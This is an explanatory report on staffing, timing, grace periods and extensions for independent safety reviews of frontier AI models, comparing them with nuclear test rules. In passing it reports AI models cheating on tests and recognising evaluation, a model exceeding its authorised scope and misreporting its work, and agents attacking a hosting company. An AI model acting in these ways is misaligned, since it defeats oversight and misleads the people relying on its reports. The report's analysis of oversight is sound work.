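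Not everyone agrees that people are the main shortage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the problem was partly money, because evaluators lack a viable business model. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that technical talent isn't what's missing, since organisations like METR already have it.

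METR has the money and the reputation and still can't fill its posts, which counts against both views, at least for METR. Smaller evaluators may well be short of money. Fortune also reports that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, which probably explains much of METR's difficulty. If so, higher pay will mostly move people from developers' safety teams to evaluators. That may be worth doing for independence, but it won't quickly increase the number of people who can do the work.

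*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a range of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that governments don't have to supply all the expertise. That would help in the long run, but at first new firms would have to recruit from the same pool of evaluators. The NTIA, a US government agency, had already warned that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind AI development.

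The same few people also do several different jobs. OpenAI gives outside evaluators early versions of its models to test before release, and uses tests from METR and from SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR has worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR also investigates incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers also use outsiders to extend their internal capacity, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists as one purpose of outside assessment.

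Demand for reviewers grew again in the autumn of 2026. As CNBC reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. An evaluator who spends the year inside one developer can learn far more about it than a visitor can, but has less time to review others.

Suppose an evaluator has 12 reviewers, and three developers launch models in the same month. If each launch needs four reviewers, none are left for the periodic review that a fourth developer expected. The evaluator postpones that review because the launches have firm dates and impatient clients, while the review may have no exact due date. The fourth developer's only mistake may have been not reserving the reviewers' time.

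A developer can reduce that risk by booking early, paying for the reserved time whether or not it is ready, and naming the individual specialists in the contract. It can also stop using specialists for work that other people can do. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of the models need scarce AI safety specialists. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, can use people trained in ordinary computer security and IT auditing. Audits of governance rely mainly on interviews and documents and need very little specialist knowledge of AI.

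Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. Monzo, a British bank, went through several arrangements as it grew, from outside auditors doing all of its internal audit work in 2018 to its own staff doing most of it by 2024. An AI developer with nothing in place could also start with outside auditors, although sharing its most sensitive information with an outside firm is riskier than sharing a bank's.

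### Illinois audits from 2028

Demand for auditors will rise again when Illinois's annual audits begin. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires them for every large developer starting on 1 January 2028. A developer that first qualifies later has 90 days. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all qualify, five companies will need an auditor in the same year.

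The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), a July column, argues that the profession these requirements describe doesn't exist yet. According to the column, accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules but haven't yet built expertise on frontier models into their methods. Evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance.

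Both columnists helped found a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a commercial interest in a new profession. Their description of the gap is still convincing. They overstate the law when they suggest it forbids a research relationship between an auditor and a developer, because the text forbids a financial interest. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice. METR is funded by donations, for example, but AI companies have given it free use of their models. A developer that wants to hire an evaluator should settle that question with its lawyers in 2027.

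The wording allows a compromise in which an accounting firm leads the audit and contracts with a few specialists for the technical parts. This would make good use of scarce specialists, though several firms might ask for the same ones.

The timing could make the shortage worse. The audit covers a section of the Act whose framework rules also start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who arrived that January would have very little to check. Developers will probably all want their first audits late in the year. The law requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, and to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. An overbooked auditor could therefore deliver the first report well into 2029.

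A developer that wants its 2028 report delivered in 2028 should write a delivery date into the contract. From the second year, large developers could also spread their audits over different months, since auditors will then have a full year of compliance to examine in any month.

### Whether automated testing relieves the shortage

Software can repeat a fixed set of tests on every new version of a model, and developers already rely on this to keep up with their own releases. If a review consists largely of such tests, automating them should free a lot of reviewers' time.

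Tests become less useful as models improve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes models scoring so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer separate them. Someone has to build harder tests, which can be expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Buying 20 for one test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the expense of running it.

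Limited access to models can also delay testing. Researchers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a limit on how much they can use it. Adding software or staff doesn't help if everyone is waiting for that connection, so a review plan should cover computing power and model access as well as people.

Models' behaviour also makes their test scores harder to trust. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested. A specialist then has to read what the model did and decide whether the score is meaningful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

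Suppose automated tests at Northfield save 12 weeks of generalists' time in each review but add six weeks of specialists' time to maintain the tests and look for cheating. Each review then needs 42 reviewer-weeks instead of 48. Ten reviews with a 15% overrun need 483 reviewer-weeks, and the urgent review brings the total to 513, which for the first time is within the 528 available.

But the shortage of specialist time is now worse. Each review needs 21 weeks of it instead of 15, so ten reviews need 210 weeks, and the three specialists have 132 between them.

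Models could also take over some of that specialist work, as when one of Anthropic's models criticised the draft of its August report. A model can read thousands of pages of test records far faster than a person can. But if reviewers need to know whether that model, or a closely related one, behaves deceptively, its favourable assessment is weak evidence until someone has checked it independently.

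Northfield would do better to use the time that automation saves to train more specialists. If three of its nine generalists learned specialist work, it would have six specialists and six generalists. Each group would then have 264 weeks for about 242 weeks of scheduled work, including overruns, so the ten reviews would fit with enough time left for the urgent one.

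## Keeping a review thorough when the release date is fixed

A developer can have enough reviewers and still give them too little time, because much of their work can't start until the model is finished. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, the reviewers lose those days and have to cut work from the review, even if they still finish it on time.

### How a punctual review fails

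Reviewers who are short of time can skip tests or run every test but put less work into each one. Skipped tests are easy to spot if someone listed the tests beforehand, but reduced effort is harder to spot.

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out its full abilities with better prompts, extra tools, further training or repeated attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, gives an invented example. A model scores 47.3% on a test under standard conditions, but 63.7% when the testers add supporting software, raise its limits on time and length, and take the best of five attempts. If the developer's alarm threshold were 60%, a team that had time only for the standard conditions would report no cause for concern, even though all its numbers were accurate.

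Reviewers can also test the wrong version of a model. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a reviewer can start testing one while training continues. The later training may then add abilities that nobody tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers sometimes update a model during a test period, which invalidates the earlier results, and that outside reviewers have little way to tell when this has happened.

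Results can also come too late to matter. METR's May review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report examined whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. By then, Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months.

Auditors call it "premature sign-off" when someone marks a step as complete before finishing the work. Such problems persist in financial auditing despite the field's long experience. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the US body that inspects audit firms has repeatedly raised concerns about lax attention to detail and box-ticking. A count of completed steps won't reveal premature sign-off, so whoever checks a safety review should pick a few steps and ask to see the test records behind them.

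### OpenAI's shortened testing in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. A current tester, the source of the quoted word in the headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said the company should have been growing more cautious rather than less.

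The sources also complained about what the tests covered. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning a model on custom data to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the final models.

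OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and described its methods openly.

The comparison with GPT-4 is a little unfair to OpenAI. A group of outside experts spent the six months probing a model that was new to everyone, whereas by 2025 the company was releasing improved models often and had tests ready to run. But the GPT-4 review does show how a longer review can help. Financial Times (2023) describes how one tester connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model then suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a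 place to make it. OpenAI learned of this early enough to block such results before the wider release.

Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about having only days to test, but it addresses the complaint about fine-tuning poorly, because running the ordinary tests faster doesn't show what a model could do after somebody retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI could have supported its claim about the checkpoints by running the same tests on both versions and publishing the differences.

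There is evidence of improvement on that last point. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post before publication.

### How long reviewers get

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to setting a standard. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026). Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more time than that, and several cases in which outsiders got much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) says that evaluation windows rarely exceed a few weeks and are often only days, while certification in aviation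 or nuclear safety takes months.

| Review | Time |
|---|---|
| Outside experts on GPT-4, before its 2023 release | Six months |
| Testers of OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Days |
| Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | One week |
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Less than a week |
| METR's pilot review of four developers, 2026 | 16 February to 16 March, or 21 weekdays |
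| METR staff member testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, 2026 | Three weeks |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

The two 2026 rows describe reviews that were not tied to a launch. Test windows for particular models released that year are harder to establish, so the table is not evidence that time pressure before launches has eased.

The pilot comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It lasted 21 weekdays, slightly longer than the EU benchmark, but METR had to divide that time among four companies. In the three-week exercise, one person attacked some of Anthropic's systems and, METR reports, discovered several novel vulnerabilities. Three weeks can evidently be productive when the task is narrow and the reviewer works inside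 the company.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find obvious weaknesses using public benchmarks and prompts they already have. They seldom have time to design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. With 20 business days, evaluators can do more of this and can run tests often enough to distinguish a real change from chance. The extra time also reduces false alarms, which should matter to a developer that wants to launch soon.

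A longer evaluation requires the developer to provide staff to oversee the evaluators for more time, and it may force a delay in the release. The model may also change so much during those four weeks that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the one customers get. The case for 20 days rests on published evaluations and expert discussion, not on an experiment that gave similar teams different amounts of time with the same model. This is good evidence that a week is too short for serious work, but it gives less support for 20 days specifically.

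The number of days is also a poor measure of how much testing evaluators can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists limits on how much they may use a model, as well as connection faults that appear only after hours of testing. An evaluator who loses eight of 20 days to such faults has only 12 days to test. Any promise about time should therefore also specify a level of access, and the developer should add back the days on which that access failed.

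Better access can make up for some lost time. For instance, if evaluators can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words, they need fewer samples for a reliable estimate. Extra documents help less, since evaluators may not have time to read them. Some kinds of deep access also take longer to use, so a developer can't offer them as a substitute for time.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It also suggests that reviewers state the length of the review in the finding itself. Its model conclusion begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which helps readers judge how much weight to give the lack of evidence.

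### Starting the clock at the final model

The simplest safeguard is a minimum review period that starts when the reviewers receive the final model. Suppose Northfield plans to launch a model on Wednesday 30 June 2027. It expects to finish the model by 24 May, which would leave 20 working days for tests and seven for staff to consider the results, but training runs three weeks late.

| | Model on schedule | Model late, launch date fixed | Model late, window fixed |
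|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers receive the final model | 24 May | 14 June | 14 June |
| Working days for tests | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Working days to consider results | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Launch | 30 June | 30 June | 21 July |

A three-week delay in training removes three-quarters of the testing if the launch date is fixed, but postpones the launch by three weeks if the length of the testing window is fixed instead. Northfield's managers will dislike a later launch, but they will know in May that every day of late training means a lost day of sales, which gives them a reason to ask the training team for honest forecasts.

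Northfield can recover some of the time by giving reviewers a checkpoint in May. They can use it to build their tests, fix faulty connections and find out which prompts work. The results that count should still come from the final model. If good preparation lets the reviewers finish testing that model early, the review can end ahead of schedule, as long as the reviewers decide when they are finished.

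The rule also needs a definition of "final". Developers make small corrections until just before release, and restarting the four-week window for each one would be unreasonable. Northfield could let the reviewers decide which changes are minor, and restart the window for any others. At the end, somebody has to confirm that customers are getting the version the reviewers tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes doing this with statistical signatures, which compare the behaviour of the tested and released versions.

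### Agreeing the tests in advance

A protected window does little good if reviewers spend it on easy tests. Before the model arrives, Northfield and its reviewers should agree on a list of tests they will not drop and how much effort each will get. A useful entry is more specific than "test for help with cyberattacks" and names the set of tasks, the safeguards switched off, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the hours specialists will spend on elicitation.

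McCaslin and colleagues ask for much of this in the published report, including the exact version tested and which safeguards were active. In one of their examples, six researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. The same headings work equally well as a plan, which makes any cuts visible. If the plan allowed 80 hours for elicitation and the reviewers managed 12, the report should give both numbers.

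Under the standard, developers should also state what results would have changed their conclusion, and they get full credit only if they also state whether they registered those conditions beforehand. In the example text, a company tells the UK and US government testing institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that attempts to get past the safeguards succeed at least 40% of the time. Registering the conditions in advance protects a review from an argument about what the results mean when only days are left and everyone involved wants to launch. It also saves time, because the staff have already had much of that argument.

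The developer will know what is on a fixed list of tests and may, even without meaning to, improve the model's behaviour on those tests alone. It may be wise to keep perhaps a fifth of the window for unannounced tests that the reviewers choose themselves.

### Publishing how long everyone had

Even with good results, someone needs time to work out whether a low score shows a weak model or a weak test, and then to persuade the people who decide on the launch. The STREAM standard therefore asks developers to state how much time the relevant teams had to consider the results before deployment. Any statement about the length of time earns partial credit, but full credit requires at least a rough figure, such as a range of dates or a number of days.

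The example text illustrates a comfortable pace. The company finishes its tests on 23 December. The evaluation team discusses them from 1 to 15 January and sends its recommendation to the company's leaders. The company releases the model on 25 January, 33 days after the last test. McCaslin and colleagues contrast this with past releases in which staff had only a few hours or days, which they regard as a sign of hurried risk management.

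STREAM grades how well tests are reported, not how good they are, so a developer could earn full credit on this item by truthfully reporting that its staff had one afternoon for testing. That would still be progress, because published dates would have revealed OpenAI's test windows in 2025 without a leak. The standard also covers only chemical and biological tests for now, although nothing about this item is specific to them.

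Northfield's entry for the late model could read:

> Reviewers received the final model on 14 June. They tested it from 14 June to 9 July and lost no days to technical faults. They completed all 11 agreed tests and two of the four they had added themselves. Staff considered the results from 12 to 20 July. We launched on 21 July.

Four sentences of dates and one of numbers would let an outsider identify most reviews that were cut short, without seeing confidential material. The outsider couldn't verify the dates or numbers, but a false date is a clear lie that any of several employees could expose, while a vague phrase such as "extensive testing" commits the company to nothing.

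### Reviewers who are already inside

Outside reviewers often spend the first part of a short review period on contracts, security checks and learning how the company's systems work. They could avoid this with standing access, which two developers began to offer in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

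These terms are clearly better than those of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve. Standing access also lets reviewers study things that no test of a finished model would reveal. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

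Evaluators get less access than the phrase "employee-like" suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. A right to request publication delays is also awkward for a pre-launch review, since a warning is much less useful if the public reads it three weeks after release.

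Working inside the company does not give a reviewer the power to stop a launch. An embedded reviewer can, however, object while there is still time to act, and can later publish the fact that the company went ahead. For that to work, the agreement should entitle the reviewer to see the launch date and the planned test window as soon as managers set them. Otherwise the reviewer may learn of both in the same week as the rest of the staff.

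### When the release gave way

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports Jain's explanation that a model that carefully stays within its instructions may also give up too easily when a task becomes hard, a fault on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved.

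In this case, the review worked as it should. The tests finished before the launch and found a specific problem, and the company changed its plans. This shows that commercial pressure doesn't always override a review, even at a company whose testers had complained in 2025.

OpenAI's decision supports only limited conclusions. The company ran the tests, set the bar and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell how close the call was or whether other models have passed with similar results. Paying customers would also have noticed the faults, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a poor account of its work is a bad product as well as a risk. A model that was pleasant to use but slightly too helpful to a bomb-maker would have tested the company's resolve more. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed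 in November.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The Straits Times reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a lot of security work can pile up while a company keeps to its launch schedule.

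### A waiting period set by law

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the law to create some of the time that reviews need. In an essay on 30 November 2026, he proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). The aim is to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

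Anthropic is trying a 14-day review period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the period starts when training ends and gives human researchers time to examine the new model. Fourteen calendar days include ten business days, half the EU benchmark for an evaluation. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would include about 43 to 64 business days, or two to three times the benchmark.

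The proposed wait would not, on its own, protect a review before a public release. It restricts what the developer's researchers may do with the model, so a company could wait the full 90 days before using it for research and still sell it to customers in the first week. Amodei addresses releases separately, calling for mandatory tests and for regulators who could block a launch, a training run or internal use. For models that stay inside the company, the wait would give reviewers time before researchers use the model, which a release date can't do because there may be no release.

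Some critics doubt that anyone could check such a wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The author accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The objection is strong against a voluntary wait that no outsider can observe, but weaker if embedded reviewers can inspect the records of what the model was used for. That is a good reason to include this right in their agreements.

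The same post raises a harder problem, which is that safety work is exempt and the company decides what counts as safety work. Suppose Northfield's new model spends the waiting period finding faults in the company's training software. Fixing them would make training more secure and probably faster. Northfield could publish a list of permitted uses before the period starts and let a reviewer rule on anything else, but some cases would remain arguable.

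Other objections concern competition. CBS News reported in September that opponents of a slowdown argue restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. Unlike a voluntary wait, a law would at least bind Anthropic's American rivals. To address competition from China, Amodei relies on controls on chip exports and limits on remote access to data centres, and thezvi agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Whether a 90-day wait would let China catch up depends on the size of that lead, which neither side can measure well.

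David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, so Anthropic and its largest rivals would bear the burden first. The rules could still make it harder for a newcomer to catch up, since it would face the full set of requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

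Thezvi mainly worries that tests and audits may not be enforceable. The leading developers already test their models before release, so a law that only requires testing would change little. A 90-day waiting period could also pass without anyone learning anything, so it would need an agreed list of tests and a rule about which results keep the model out of use. Amodei suggests that an agency should set such thresholds, but the essay proposes no values for them.

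## Deciding whether to grant an extension

Even a well-staffed review will sometimes be unfinished on its due date, and somebody then has to decide whether to allow more time. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late. It said its teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation, and that this had made the evaluations better. In the same announcement, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

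The case for the change is that two careful rounds of testing a year may well protect people better than four rushed ones, because a rushed test can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not let the model reason step by step before answering, or had not taken the best of several attempts, though both techniques tend to raise scores.

The case against the extension is that Anthropic rewrote the rule after missing the deadline, and judged for itself that the lapse posed minimal risk. The remedy was also far larger than the problem, since Anthropic was three days late and gave itself three more months. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, but a company could conclude that after missing any deadline. The missing techniques are among the simplest available, so a checklist might have fixed that fault without a longer interval,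 and Anthropic did start tracking such gaps systematically.

Anthropic gave no figures for the improvement in its announcement, but some internal records would help to settle the question:

- **Scores from before and after the extra three days.** If any rose enough to change a judgement about risk, the delay was worth having.
- **Hours spent on elicitation in each round.** If they roughly doubled when the interval did, Anthropic exchanged frequency for depth. If they stayed the same, it simply tested half as often.
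- **Drafts of the new policy.** A proposal for six months written before the overrun would suggest that the missed date was not the real reason.

Without those records, the case for allowing more time in each round is stronger than the case for doubling the interval. A short grace period would have covered the overrun.

### How nuclear plants handle late tests

The rules for late equipment tests at US nuclear plants are written before any test is late, so the people who need more time don't set the terms. A plant's technical specifications, part of its operating licence, list the equipment that must work and how often staff must test it. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes model versions, including *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse reactors.

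Under rule SR 3.0.2, a test is on time if staff perform it within 1.25 times the stated interval of the previous test, so a test due every 18 months can be up to four and a half months late. The NRC's *Line-Item Improvements in Technical Specifications* (1989), a letter to plant owners, explains that conditions are sometimes unsuitable for a test, such as when another safety system is out of service for maintenance.

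The allowance doesn't cover tests that the NRC requires only "once", such as a check that must come before a reactor returns to power. AI developers could likewise allow some grace on a six-monthly report but none on a review required before a release.

A 25% allowance on Anthropic's three-month interval would have added about 22 days. The 2024 evaluations would then have been on time, and Anthropic could have argued separately for a longer interval.

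A grace period set as a percentage of the review interval grows when the interval does. When the NRC set out how plants could move from 18-month to 24-month testing, the latest permitted date went from 22.5 months to 30, so adding six months to the interval added seven and a half to the limit. A developer can avoid this by stating its grace period in days.

SR 3.0.3 applies when staff discover that they missed a test, even after counting the 25% allowance. Normally they would have to treat the equipment as out of order at once, which can lead to a shutdown. The rule instead gives them 24 hours from the discovery or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to do the test, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. If they delay the test beyond 24 hours, they must assess and manage the risk. If the time runs out or the equipment fails the test, they must immediately treat it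 as out of order.

The limit used to be 24 hours or one interval, whichever was shorter. When the NRC (2001) proposed the longer limit, it argued that the vast majority of tests find the equipment working and that it is sometimes safer to delay a test. But plants may use the rule only for unintentional misses, and must do the test at the first reasonable opportunity. They must also log every miss where inspectors can see it, because the NRC expected the added risk to stay small only if misses stayed rare.

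### What a longer interval costs

The same notice gives a formula for the effect of testing less often. It applies to standby equipment, such as a pump that sits idle until an accident:

q = ½ × λ × T

Here q is the average probability that the equipment won't work when it's needed, λ (lambda) is how often it fails, and T is the time between tests. The half is there because a failure occurs, on average, midway between two tests.

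Suppose one of Northfield's misuse filters fails silently about once in 100 months, so λ is 0.01 a month. If Northfield tests the filter every six months, it is off 3% of the time without anyone knowing. If Northfield always waits 25% longer between tests, T is 7.5 months and the figure is 3.75%. With yearly tests, it is 6%.

The NRC adds that if a missed test covers several components, the assessment should consider whether one cause could disable them all. A single software flag did this on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

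The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is a fair approximation for a filter. It works badly for a model's dangerous abilities, which can increase suddenly. For those, what has changed since the last review matters more than how many months have passed.

AI developers should be wary of copying the NRC's generous time limit for making up missed tests. Nearly all nuclear plant tests pass, and shutting down a reactor to perform one carries its own risks. When a risk report is late, the AI systems it covers may have changed a great deal, and delaying a launch until the report is ready costs money but seldom endangers anyone. Under the NRC's limit, if Northfield discovered in month eight that it had missed a six-monthly report, it could wait until month 14 to publish. The rule's conditions would suit AI developers better, especially the requirements to log misses and assess the risk.

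The condition that staff must expect a pass is hard to apply when no test has ever been done. The regulator and the industry discussed this case in the NRC's *Applicability of SR 3.0.3 to SRs that Have Never Been Performed* (2009). A developer that wants to postpone its first compliance review also has no earlier result to point to, so it should get less time than a developer with a good recent review.

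Nuclear plants also treat a single late test differently from a permanent change to the test interval. Some plants set their own intervals, but according to the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, they may revise them only by a prescribed method that accounts for risk. The group has written separate guidance for one-time changes. Anthropic's announcement combined the two, so the same explanation had to justify both a three-day delay and a permanent change.

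### Fifteen business days under the EU Code

The European Commission's Code of Practice has a narrower rule. A developer normally gives the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market, and any updated report within five business days of confirming it. Measure 7.7 lets the developer take up to 15 more business days, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay.

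In the interim report, the developer must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, state what would undermine that justification, and explain how it decided to go ahead. It must also describe any material change in the wider risk landscape. It can leave out the full test results, the description of safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while the model is already on sale.

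An extension gives the developer extra days to deliver the report, not to test the model. The developer must still complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. If it deliberately changes a model already on sale, it must finish the updated report before customers get the change.

It is less clear whether the routine six-monthly updates qualify. The code allows the delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and a routine update involves no launch. A developer whose update is due on 1 March 2027 should ask the AI Office before assuming it has until 22 March. Measure 1.3, which requires the yearly framework assessment, does not allow any delay.

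The Code's fixed number of days is easier to check than a flexible schedule like the one California's SB 53 lets developers propose for their internal-use summaries. The interim report is also a good idea for voluntary reviews, because readers get something on the original date and the developer has to commit to a conclusion.

### How a grace period turns ten reviews into eight

A grace period can reduce the number of reviews without making any of them late. Suppose Northfield promises a review every six months with a 25% (1.5-month) grace period, and counts each new due date from the day it finished the last review. If it uses the full grace period every time, its reviews are 7.5 months apart, and it completes 8 in five years instead of 10. All eight are on time under Northfield's rules, so its on-time rate is 100%.

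The remedy is to set each due date by the original calendar, so that finishing one review late doesn't move the next one. The table shows the month in which Northfield would finish each review if it used the full grace period every time.

| Review | Original due date | Finished, if dates run from the last completion | Finished, if dates stay on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | Month 7.5 | Month 7.5 |
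| 2 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 13.5 |
| 4 | Month 24 | Month 30 | Month 25.5 |
| 6 | Month 36 | Month 45 | Month 37.5 |
| 8 | Month 48 | Month 60 | Month 49.5 |
| 10 | Month 60 | Month 75 | Month 61.5 |

With anchored dates, Northfield would still finish the tenth review six weeks late, just after the five years end, but no review would be lost. If each due date ran from the last completion instead, it would finish the tenth review 15 months late.

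If due dates stay anchored to the original schedule, a review that is six weeks late leaves staff only four and a half months until the next one is due, which could bring back the rushed testing that Anthropic wanted to avoid. The shorter interval is still better than losing a fifth of the reviews, and it gives managers a reason to save the grace period for when they need it.

Anchored dates also stop a developer from losing time when it publishes early. Anthropic instead counts each deadline from its last Risk Report, so publishing ten days early in August 2026 brought its next deadline forward by ten days.

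Nuclear plants also schedule each test from the last completion, and the NRC once limited the drift differently, by capping the total of any three consecutive intervals at 3.25 times the normal interval. With that cap, Northfield would complete at least nine reviews in five years. The NRC dropped the cap in 1989. It had been routinely granting exceptions for tests that need a shutdown, and plants had to track every extension. The cap could also force staff to run a test at a bad time. The NRC still let plants extend an interval by up to 25%, but warned them not to do so repeatedly for convenience.

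That kind of warning is more useful in an industry where inspectors can read the test records. Outsiders can't do that at most AI developers, but they can check a published schedule to see whether a review is late.

### Seven questions for any request

Some delays will exceed any grace period. Whoever decides on a longer extension should get written answers to these questions before the original due date:

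1. What is the reason? It should be a specific problem that more time will solve. A team that is too busy in February will probably be too busy in April.
2. How much risk does the delay add? The answer should list what has changed since the last review, including models, tools, users and safeguards.
3. What will limit that risk in the meantime? The developer might hold back new models or publish the finished parts of the review.
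4. What is the new date? It should be a day on the calendar, with a stated consequence for missing it, and the date of the following review should not move.
5. Who approves the extension? It should be somebody who is not responsible for the launch or for the late review.
6. Will the developer publish the decision and the reason before the original date? If not, outsiders can't tell an extension from a lapse.
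7. How many extensions has this review had before? One is unremarkable. After two in a row, the board should ask whether the interval or the staffing is wrong.

Suppose Northfield's risk report is due on 1 March 2027, and the head of safety sends this request on 19 February:

> On 16 February a storage fault destroyed the records of our cyberattack tests. Repeating the tests will take until 5 March, and we need a week to consider the results. We ask to publish on 15 March. Since the last report we have released one model, which we tested before release, and have not given any model new tools. Until the report is out, we will not release any models or add any tools. We will publish the finished sections on 1 March. The board's risk committee will decide, and we will announce its decision by 24 February. If we miss 15 March, the matter goes to the full board. This is the first extension for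 our risk reports, and the next report is still due on 1 September.

The committee should approve the extension. The answer on risk is the weakest, because nobody knows what the lost tests would have shown. But the delay is only two weeks, and the freeze prevents Northfield from adding to the risk before it has the results. The committee might reasonably ask for a second copy of the records this time.

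Now suppose the request had come from the head of product:

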